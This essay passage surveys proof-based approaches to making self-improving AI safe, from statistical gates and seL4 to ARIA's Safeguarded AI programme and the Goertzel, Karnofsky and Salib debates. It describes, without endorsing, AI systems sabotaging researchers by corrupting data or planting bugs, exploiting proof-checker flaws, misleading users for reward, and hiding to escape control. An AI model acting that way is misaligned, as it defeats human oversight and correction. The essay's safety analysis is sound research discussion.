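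These figures depend heavily on how well the measurements separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the curves were five standard deviations apart, the classifier would accept nearly 600,000 changes, more than the verifier. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems. The classifier would do far worse at that level, but these results do not show what better measurements could achieve.

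The impossibility result does not apply if the measurements separate the two kinds of change perfectly, or if designers restrict the system in advance to changes they know are safe. It may not apply if the set of possible changes is finite. If the allowed risk falls slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/(n ln² n), both conditions can hold, although the number of accepted changes grows very slowly. For 100 steps or fewer, Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough.

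The theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes stays within a fixed limit, so a gate can also avoid the result by gathering more evidence as its allowance shrinks. The hundredth test in the earlier table uses twice as many tasks as the first, and so still has a 90% probability of detecting a gain of 0.02. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, even though the Statistical Gödel Machine also relies on evidence instead of proof.

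### A safe region around a known model

The verifier in the comparison starts with one version of the system that someone has shown to be safe by a margin m. It also needs a constant L such that moving the system's parameters by a distance d changes the relevant behaviour by at most L × d. Any version within a distance of m/L from the first is then safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those versions.

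The bound does not apply to this gate because its input is the parameters themselves instead of a summary. Two versions with identical parameters cannot differ in safety, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap when described by their parameters. The important difference between the two kinds of gate is therefore partly their input, and the bound would also not apply to a classifier that measured distance from a safe model.

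This verifier can accept changes without end, but that does not mean the system can keep improving, because every accepted version lies within the same small region around the starting point. To go further, designers have to show that a new starting point is safe and draw a new region around it. Scrivens estimates that for a model with seven billion parameters, the region has room for only about two steps of training.

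Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 parameters added to the model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the region passed, and the gate would have accepted about 35% of safe changes. But 50 successes alone cannot exclude a failure rate of 5%. Scrivens also estimated L from samples instead of proving it, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. The estimate gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the tests inside the region provide little evidence about whether the formula puts the boundary in the right place.

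Perplexity is easy to define and measure, unlike the harms people fear from advanced AI. The theory assumes that every version counts as safe or unsafe, so it compares ways of enforcing a definition of safety but doesn't provide one.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A verifier that measures distances can approve only successors that closely resemble the current system. For a more capable successor, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposed a method from theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. The verifier gains overwhelming evidence for a mathematical claim that it could not have worked out alone.

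For example, suppose the prover claims that two large road maps differ in more than the names of their towns. The verifier cannot try every way of renaming the towns, so it secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, shuffles the names and asks the prover which map it used. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If the maps differ only in their names, the shuffled map contains no clue, and even a superintelligent prover will be right only half the time. If the verifier runs this test 20 times, a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing every time. With 100 tests, the chance is less than one in 10^30.

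Secret coin tosses protect the verifier, so it does not have to be as clever as the prover or trust the prover's motives. This makes the method attractive for a chain of successors, each of which would have to convince a weaker predecessor. With 100 rounds per claim, the chance of being fooled even once in a million checks is below one in 10^24, by the union bound. Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, the verifier does not need a representative sample of the tasks the successor will face.

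The claim has to be mathematical, however. Carlson suggested encoding the axioms and rules of an AI's behaviour control system as prime numbers, so that a verifier could use number theory to check whether the AI's behaviour follows them. The prover could then convince people that a successor obeys the rules, but people would still need another reason to believe that an AI that obeys them is safe.

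## Proof applied to real software and learned models

Interactive proofs, like every other method of proof, need an exact claim to prove. Engineers have exact claims about some working software and have proved a few of them. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system, which shows how far current verification is from a theorem about a self-improving AI.

### An operating-system kernel with 200,000 lines of proof

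A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage the whole system. seL4 is a very small kernel that leaves everything else, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs with fewer privileges. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, checked by Isabelle, that the kernel's C code always behaves as a formal specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never freezes while handling a request and never runs an intruder's code with kernel privileges.

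The research paper on this work, *seL4*, uses a tiny program to show what a proof adds to testing:

```
if (x < y)  z = x / y
else        z = y / x
```

Testing the program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 runs both branches without error. But it divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A tester would soon spot this in two lines of code, though nobody can be sure of spotting every such case in thousands of lines.

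Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the size of the job:

| Part of the project | Size |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Code that the proof covers | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages |
| Total effort, including design and coding | About 25 person-years |

The proof has about 27 lines for each verified line of code. Roughly 12 of the 25 person-years went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries. At the overall rate of 300 lines per person-year, verifying a program of 15 million lines would take 50,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code.

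seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers take for granted. They have not verified the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as described and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets does not cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The original proof also assumed that the compiler correctly translates C into machine code. On some processors, the developers have since removed that assumption by verifying the machine code too.

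The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. In that time the developers found small defects in every category that the proof left out, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. They also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as one for several processor cores. This is good evidence that proof reduces defects, because the same careful project produced both the verified and the unverified code.

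A self-improving AI would be much harder to verify than the kernel, which doesn't rewrite itself. The kernel's specification also states exactly what should happen after each request, and the designers simplified the kernel to make the proof easier, for example by allowing interruptions at only a few chosen points.

### What researchers can prove about a neural network

Programmers write each line of an operating system kernel for a reason, and a proof can follow those reasons. The weights of a neural network come from training, so nobody has written down why each one has its value. The specification is often missing too. For example, no formula defines which pictures show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore prove narrower claims about what a network outputs for a given range of inputs.

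This network has one input and two artificial neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its own input is positive:

```
y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2)
```

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 1 and 3. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. The first gives at most 2 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 2, which does not settle the question. A verifier can then split the range. If x is at most 2, the second neuron gives 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is above 2, both neurons are active and y = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1, so the claim is true in both cases.

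Every neuron can be active or inactive, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid checking most of them one by one by using quick bounds that rule out many cases at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a related method on experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with 300 neurons each. They proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong turn to the right. Later tools have handled larger networks, but usually for properties such as robustness, which means that a slight change to a picture does not change the network's label, even if that label is wrong.

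Nobody has a comparable proof about the general behaviour of a large language model. Scrivens's experiment with GPT-2 concerned only how well the model predicts text. Even a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, as Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the plan for a British research programme she directs.

Ammann considers neural certificates a promising alternative. They are based on Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to show that a system settles down. Suppose a controller has to hold a grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and let d be the distance from that target. If the controller at least halves d every second, then d² falls to a quarter or less each second, and the frequency must return to 50. The function d² is the certificate, because its steady fall proves stability without tracing every possible future. Nobody can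 write such a function by hand for a complicated system, but people can train a second neural network to act as one. A separate checker then confirms that the network's output always falls. The training can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound. The certificate still proves stability only for the grid described in the model.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

Another way round the difficulty is to keep neural networks out of the systems that need a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using them for discovery and then leaving them behind. Their plan has three steps:

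1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns these into ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. George Necula introduced such "proof-carrying code" in a 1998 thesis.
3. A global standard requires chips and operating systems to check the proof and run nothing without a valid one.

The second step could draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal calculations do. Suppose a network trained to add the whole numbers from 1 to n has learned to compute n(n+1)/2. Researchers who recognise that formula in its weights could write it as one line of code, prove the line correct and discard the network. Misreading the weights would do no harm, because the proof covers the code that runs. This works for sums because the right answer has an exact definition. Code extracted from a network that recognises pedestrians would still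 lack a specification to prove it against. An AI could also write the code directly, without anyone studying a network's weights.

The third step moves the gate for self-modifications into the hardware. An AI could design any successor it liked, but chips that followed the standard would run only successors that came with a proof. Checking a proof takes little compute, and a program of about 300 lines can check any proof in the MetaMath system. Tegmark and Omohundro also want formal rules for changing the rules, such as a fixed voting procedure before anyone updates what a device will accept. That would address how to replace the gate itself, a problem the Statistical Gödel Machine leaves open.

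They illustrate the plan with terrorists who use an AI to make a virus. Design software would not produce the virus, data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without proofs of safety. Each safeguard needs its own specification, and some are much harder to write than others. "Nobody gets into this computer without valid credentials" is fairly easy to state formally, but "this molecule is safe for humans" is not. The plan also depends on universal adoption, because attackers could use chips from any factory that left out the check.

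### Guaranteed Safe AI, and a car that has to stop

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal that allows neural networks in the finished system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system by three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

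Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each version would give if it worked. World models range from none at all to a model that researchers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof that people can read and check. Standard tests reach only level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

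One example is a self-driving car. Its specification is a rulebook for legal and safe driving, with a smaller set of core rules for unusual situations. The world model covers the car, the road, the weather and other road users. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how such a proof could work. Suppose the core rule is that a moving car never hits a pedestrian. The car travels at 10 metres per second, and the backup brakes whenever a pedestrian comes within 25 metres. The world model contains these assumptions:

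- The brakes respond after half a second and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second.
- Pedestrians may move in any direction, at up to 3 metres per second.
- The sensors detect every pedestrian before the distance falls to 25 metres.

After the backup reacts, the car travels 5 metres before the brakes respond and another 10 while slowing down. It stops after 2.5 seconds, and a pedestrian can cover at most 7.5 metres in that time. A pedestrian who started 25 metres away is therefore still at least 17.5 metres from where the car began to react, and the car has travelled only 15. The rule holds whatever the pedestrian does, because the proof requires only a maximum speed for the pedestrian, not a prediction of their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other systems too complex to model in detail.

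As with the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, a developer who replaced the neural network that normally drives the car would not need a new proof, provided that the new network could not alter the backup. But the proof no longer applies if any of its assumptions is false. For example, a child could step out from behind a parked van, or the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second on ice, so that it would need 46.5 metres to stop instead of 22.5.

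Dalrymple and colleagues apply the standard compounding formula to such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions per second, the guarantee is about 96% for one hour of driving and about 3% for 100 hours. The actual probability of safety could be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause an accident, but the proof alone cannot show that it is.

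Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a dangerous AI would itself need accurate predictions to carry out complicated plans, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing. Such an AI might rely on a model that no person could inspect. It would also need to predict only the consequences of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. They also note that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because monitors can check only assumptions that someone has written down.

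### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such methods would not produce strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. He thought they would, at best, cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. In the online discussion that followed, Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries. Engineers build them by following rules about structures and materials. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof in Lean that the design obeys those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

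Another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and he wanted proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. These would be stronger than proofs that a design follows the ordinary rules, but someone would have to specify the class completely, and the attackers might be cleverer than that person.

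Dickson also argued that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro answered that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are known, and that researchers are now encoding the models of individual engineering fields in Lean. Critics replied that each field uses its own approximations and fills the gaps with measurements. Nobody could work out from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that, in medicine, perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

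One participant worried about harm outside the system and asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need to describe every machine the program might reach. Omohundro answered criticism of this kind by saying that he and Tegmark mainly wanted more mundane things, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys. He did not count deciding which DNA sequences are safe among the early targets. These aims make the proposal more believable but narrower than in the 2023 paper, where proofs would let an owner be sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

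The two sides came closest to agreeing when they discussed a 2024 accident in which a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro saw it as a failure of safety engineering. A critic replied that a model of the ship built from basic physics would be too complicated to prove anything about, while a circuit diagram would make the proof too easy because it assumes the power supply never fails. Omohundro accepted that proof cannot prevent physical failures, but argued that engineers can still put a limit on how probable they are and design systems that reduce the damage.

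Omohundro also conceded that the rarity of formal methods in industry is some evidence that they are hard to use, but he expected AI to change this by making attacks more dangerous and proofs easier to produce. He agreed that a hostile AI might hide and build its own hardware, and thought the period before all AI ran on proved infrastructure would be the most dangerous. Hardware that requires proofs therefore offers the least protection during that period, when the first self-improving systems might appear.

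### Proofs written by AI

Omohundro's prediction that proofs would become easier to produce has held up well so far. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean.

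The same ability now extends to software. In "vericoding", an AI receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Even the lowest rate is useful, because the checker rejects every failed attempt and the AI can try again.

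Early in 2026 a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is important, and the result shows that AI can help to verify more than textbook exercises. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also has this property, so a full specification would also have to set requirements for the compressed file.

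AI has also made it much easier to produce code that nobody has verified. Ammann's programme plan describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, without help, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, designing and verifying that much code would take more than 50 person-years.

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification and the assumptions, and Ammann wants tools that help people examine both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. For a program that sorts lists, one candidate might require only that the output be in order, while another also requires it to contain the same items as the input. An AI could point out that a program that always returns an empty list meets only the first. The choice is easy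 here because people know what a sorted list looks like. The method would be less reliable for choosing between two definitions of harm, where the disputed cases might lie decades ahead or involve technology that does not exist yet.

An AI that searches hard for proofs may find a flaw in the proof checker and use it to "prove" something false. Ammann therefore includes proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

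### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the idea behind the programme, which is to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) promised a toolkit for building safety measures around any advanced AI, with the rigour expected of critical infrastructure. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only under a mathematical guarantee, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

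The programme's three parts covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Nine teams received funding for the applications part in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One project dealt with the supply of medicines.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities the programme needed without its help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this part to the tools.

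ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. The agency says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her plan of May 2026, she says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society's software harder to attack, and no longer aims to establish proof as a condition for using powerful AI.

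ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. In the funding call, Ammann described eight-week rounds of work, with an independent team trying to break the results in each round. Later applicants could request £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team until 31 October 2026, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call.

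In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research portfolio and moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that includes the programme, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA kept the area's full remit and all active funding. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much they can help with proofs depends partly on how reliable they are.

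## Whether building should wait for a proof

Nobody can yet state a theorem that would show a self-improving AI to be safe, let alone prove one. Anyone who demands a proof before the first run is therefore asking developers to stop for an unknown number of years, perhaps for good. Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI, gave an early and detailed answer to that demand in 2010.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

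Goertzel knew the other side well. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, helped fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008, and he was the institute's Director of Research for a while. When he later wrote about OpenCog on his blog, readers told him that creating such an AI without a proof of friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, and they hoped he would fail.

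Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, replied to them. The "Scary Idea" is his name for the claim that people who work towards advanced general AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design are very likely to bring about the end of the human race. He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from conversations and scattered writings. IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published the full essay, which lists four premises:

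1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

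Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until some AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about what a takeoff would lead to without a proof, and he thought the outcome depended on features of the AI that researchers had yet to identify.

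That last disagreement matters most, because the fourth premise comes close to restating the conclusion. The claim about random minds gives that premise little support because, as Goertzel later pointed out, nobody is proposing to build a random mind. He planned to give an AI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully as part of society.

He also doubted that provable safety was feasible. People don't know how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, and he suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its goals through self-modification, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

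He therefore proposed learning from early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants and robot butlers. Researchers would study the ethics and intelligence of these systems and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. If researchers waited for a proof, people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AI than about a hard takeoff.

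Experience since then supports part of this plan. Experiments on real systems have revealed faults that nobody had derived from theory, such as the insecure instruction that later versions inherited in Roesner and Kohno's study. Conitzer writes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone had clearly anticipated them. But people could still correct all of these systems. If a system could resist correction, they would discover such a fault too late to fix it. If self-improving AI is as unpredictable as Goertzel believes, a proof is less likely, but an early system's good behaviour is also a weaker guide to how its successors will behave.

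### What his critics conceded

In an online discussion of the essay, one reader argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would need empathy, because without it the AI would miss endless gains from cooperation. Others appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can make one chip or write 10 reports. The AI gives up one chip for each report it writes, while the person gives up a tenth of a chip. If the AI trades the person half a chip for each report, both gain.

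Critics replied that the principle assumes neither side can turn the other into something more useful. If the AI could use the land and energy that keep the person alive to make 50 more chips an hour, it would gain more by taking that land and energy than by trading. Economists can usually ignore this option because people rarely have it with each other, but a much more powerful AI might well have it.

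Goertzel returned to his essay in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. He complained that people at the institute would say an unproved AI was almost sure to destroy humanity but, when challenged, would say only that the risk was not zero. He wanted the institute to give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the arguments.

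This was a real concession, but it does not settle whether to wait. Developers can have good reason to hold back without being almost certain of disaster, and a 5% risk might be enough. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) again objects that formal arguments that terrible outcomes are possible are often discussed as if they showed that such outcomes were likely. This objection is a good answer to the Scary Idea as he worded it, but a poor one to the weaker claim that the risk is too high to take without better evidence. Goertzel offered no estimate of the risk himself.

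Goertzel also suspected that a highly intelligent system could not stay devoted to a stupid goal, such as rearranging every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a system would be unlikely to change its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given. Goertzel replied that real minds are partly driven by processes other than their explicit goals, so the system might drift towards something else. But he gave no reason why a system that drifts away from bad goals would keep good ones. Yudkowsky wanted proof to prevent that kind of drift.

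### Karnofsky's case against relying on a theory

Goertzel thought waiting for a proof was impractical, and Karnofsky (2012) argued that acting on one would be dangerous. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that its goals were friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. The institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The formal definition of safety might not capture what its designers meant, or it might capture their meaning exactly and still lead to a disaster they had not foreseen. The AI's world model might also have a flaw that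 appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.

He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way. This is a strong objection to switching on an all-powerful AI because of a proof, but a weaker one to requiring a proof as well as tests. Adding a proof would do harm only if it led people to test less, or to choose a more dangerous design because it was easier to prove things about.

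Karnofsky believed the institute was making the second mistake, because it concentrated on agents and neglected tools. Both kinds of system work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports it and its likely effects. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. He thought even self-improvement could work this way. A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The improved tool might then help people so much with the problem of Friendly AI that any earlier theory would be irrelevant.

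Yudkowsky replied that building such a tool safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. Its programmers would have to define what counts as a good report. If the tool scored reports by how accurate people's beliefs turned out to be, it might favour predictions that came true only because people heard them. If it scored them by results, it might give people false information because acting on it would lead to a result the tool rated highly. People also could not check many of its answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, they might have to trust its prediction of how the protein would fold.

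Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of tools. A car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's permission, because the delay would defeat the purpose. Companies have since turned language models into agents because agents are useful, which supports his view. A rule that allowed only tools would therefore need enforcement, much like a rule that required proofs.

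Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. AI has so far improved without such a jump, as he expected. But AI agents now help to build their successors, so whether an AI's goals survive self-improvement has become a practical question.

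### Ten per cent against sixteen

Even someone who would trust a proof has to consider what other developers will do in the meantime. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Sotala and a co-author, describes the institute's plan as developing a perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one. The two writers saw no reason to expect the institute to win that race, because teams that accept imperfect methods have fewer constraints. They also thought that any practical system would need shortcuts that the theory did not cover, so even a system based on a proof would need the same ordinary safety measures as other AIs.

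They illustrated the choice with invented numbers. The institute's approach might have a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while another approach might have a 40% chance of producing a method that is only 40% safe. If AI is coming anyway and only these methods could make it safe, the first approach gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and the second gives 16% (40% of 40%).

The result depends on assumptions that people on the two sides do not share:

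| Assumption | Proof | Imperfect method |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 10% | 16% |
| The imperfect method fails 70% of the time | 10% | 12% |
| The imperfect method fails 99% of the time | 10% | 0.4% |
| The imperfect method has to work twice, with independent chances | 10% | 6.4% |
| A rival finishes before half of the successful proofs | 5% | 16% |
| A finished proof leads to a good outcome only 10% of the time | 1% | 16% |

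The rows with failure rates of 70% and 99% reflect a real disagreement. Sotala and his co-author accepted that their conclusion might be wrong if imperfect methods had a 99% chance of leading to an immediate unfriendly explosion. They added that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means about 70%. The imperfect method is still slightly better at 70%, and the two approaches are equal at 75%. The choice therefore depends on how much to trust a few people's intuitions.

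Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and that he knew their real chance was zero. He repeated that separate risks compound over many self-modifications, and argued that people who are content with 40% never study the problem closely enough to notice. He denied holding out for perfect safety. He wanted to avoid a separate risk at every change, and said that even a method that did this could fail in other ways. His reply has the same weak points as his original argument, since failures may be correlated and people may be able to reverse many of them.

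The comparison also leaves out the possibility of stopping. If everyone would wait, nobody would build the AI unless a proof was found. By the original numbers, the imperfect method has a 40% chance of being developed and then a 60% chance of failing, which gives a 24% chance of disaster. Waiting for a sound proof would give no chance of disaster, although people would go without the AI's benefits in the 90% of cases where no proof appeared. The argument for the imperfect method therefore depends on competition, or on a belief that delay is very harmful.

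Researchers can pursue both approaches. If the chances of success were independent and work on one did not slow the other, the proof would give a good outcome 10% of the time and the imperfect method another 14.4%, for a total of 24.4%. Sotala and his co-author recommended working on both in parallel, though they recognised that resources were limited and that the institute might do best to concentrate on the theory that hardly anyone else was studying.

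### Leaving the problem to an AI

Karnofsky's tool was meant to help people solve the problem of Friendly AI. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument. If people can build an AI that is capable and aligned, meaning it pursues the aims they intend, they may be able to leave the problem of stable self-improvement to that AI. It could work out how to build a safe successor or decide that it was too early to try. On this view, designers don't have to solve the Löbian obstacle before building anything.

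This greatly reduces what people have to establish in advance, but they still need good evidence that the first AI is aligned and that it knows the limits of its own judgement. Suppose there is a 90% chance that both are true and, if they are, a 99% chance that all later versions will be safe. The chance of a good outcome by this route is then about 89%. Making the later steps perfectly safe would add less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the first AI from 90% to 95% would add about five.

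Conitzer makes a similar point about proposals to automate alignment research entirely. Creating the AI that takes over the research is then "the last bit of alignment work we do", and he doubts that people can do it well without a clear picture of what might go wrong. He considers one possible exception, an AI that faithfully simulates human beings and so keeps getting something like human advice, but this is not currently feasible. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people. The aligned AI would contain that sort of model anyway, so the simulation would not provide an independent check.

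How much people can safely delegate to an AI also depends on what it does when it cannot solve the alignment problem. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it might refuse to build a successor, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten its creator just as it would threaten people. An AI that understood this would not want to build a successor until it knew how to align it.

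Copying an AI's goal into its successor would not always help. If the goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", an exact copy would make the successor compete with the first AI for metal. Training the successor on the same reward would not be enough either. Suppose training rewarded the first AI for making paper clips, but it learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would then earn more reward but fail by the first AI's own standard.

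Salib thinks an AI will probably first recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, then become able to build one, and only later learn to align it, because each ability is harder than the last. Progress would therefore level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", giving people time to solve alignment themselves.

This outcome would be welcome, but present systems give little reason to count on it. The AI in Conitzer's informal trial readily trained another model and then improved it, and Claude now does much of the work of developing new Claude models. These examples are not fair tests of Salib's argument, because people gave the instructions and the systems may not have lasting goals of their own to protect. They also show a limit of the argument, since Salib accepts that people might use an AI with no understanding of its own goals to improve other AIs, which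 he calls a serious danger.

He also suggests that AIs might stop people from building more capable systems, for instance by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. This could delay a dangerous successor, but it would mean the developers had already lost control of their existing AI.

### From a theory to a halt

The institute that had wanted to build the first Friendly AI eventually concluded that nobody should build a superhuman AI with current knowledge. Yudkowsky led its founding in 2000, and Goertzel recalls that in the early years many supporters expected Yudkowsky to solve the problem any day. In 2010 its researchers were still looking for a design they could prove safe and were not trying to build an AI. By 2015 the institute had hired a series of young mathematicians, who were proving theorems that Goertzel found interesting but that had no particular practical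 implications yet.

Some of this work led to the results on tiling and logical induction, but none of it produced a design for a safe AI. Meanwhile, companies built increasingly capable systems by training large neural networks, which the theory did not describe. In January 2024 the institute announced that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and that research would be a lower priority than policy and public communication. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case for a halt to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

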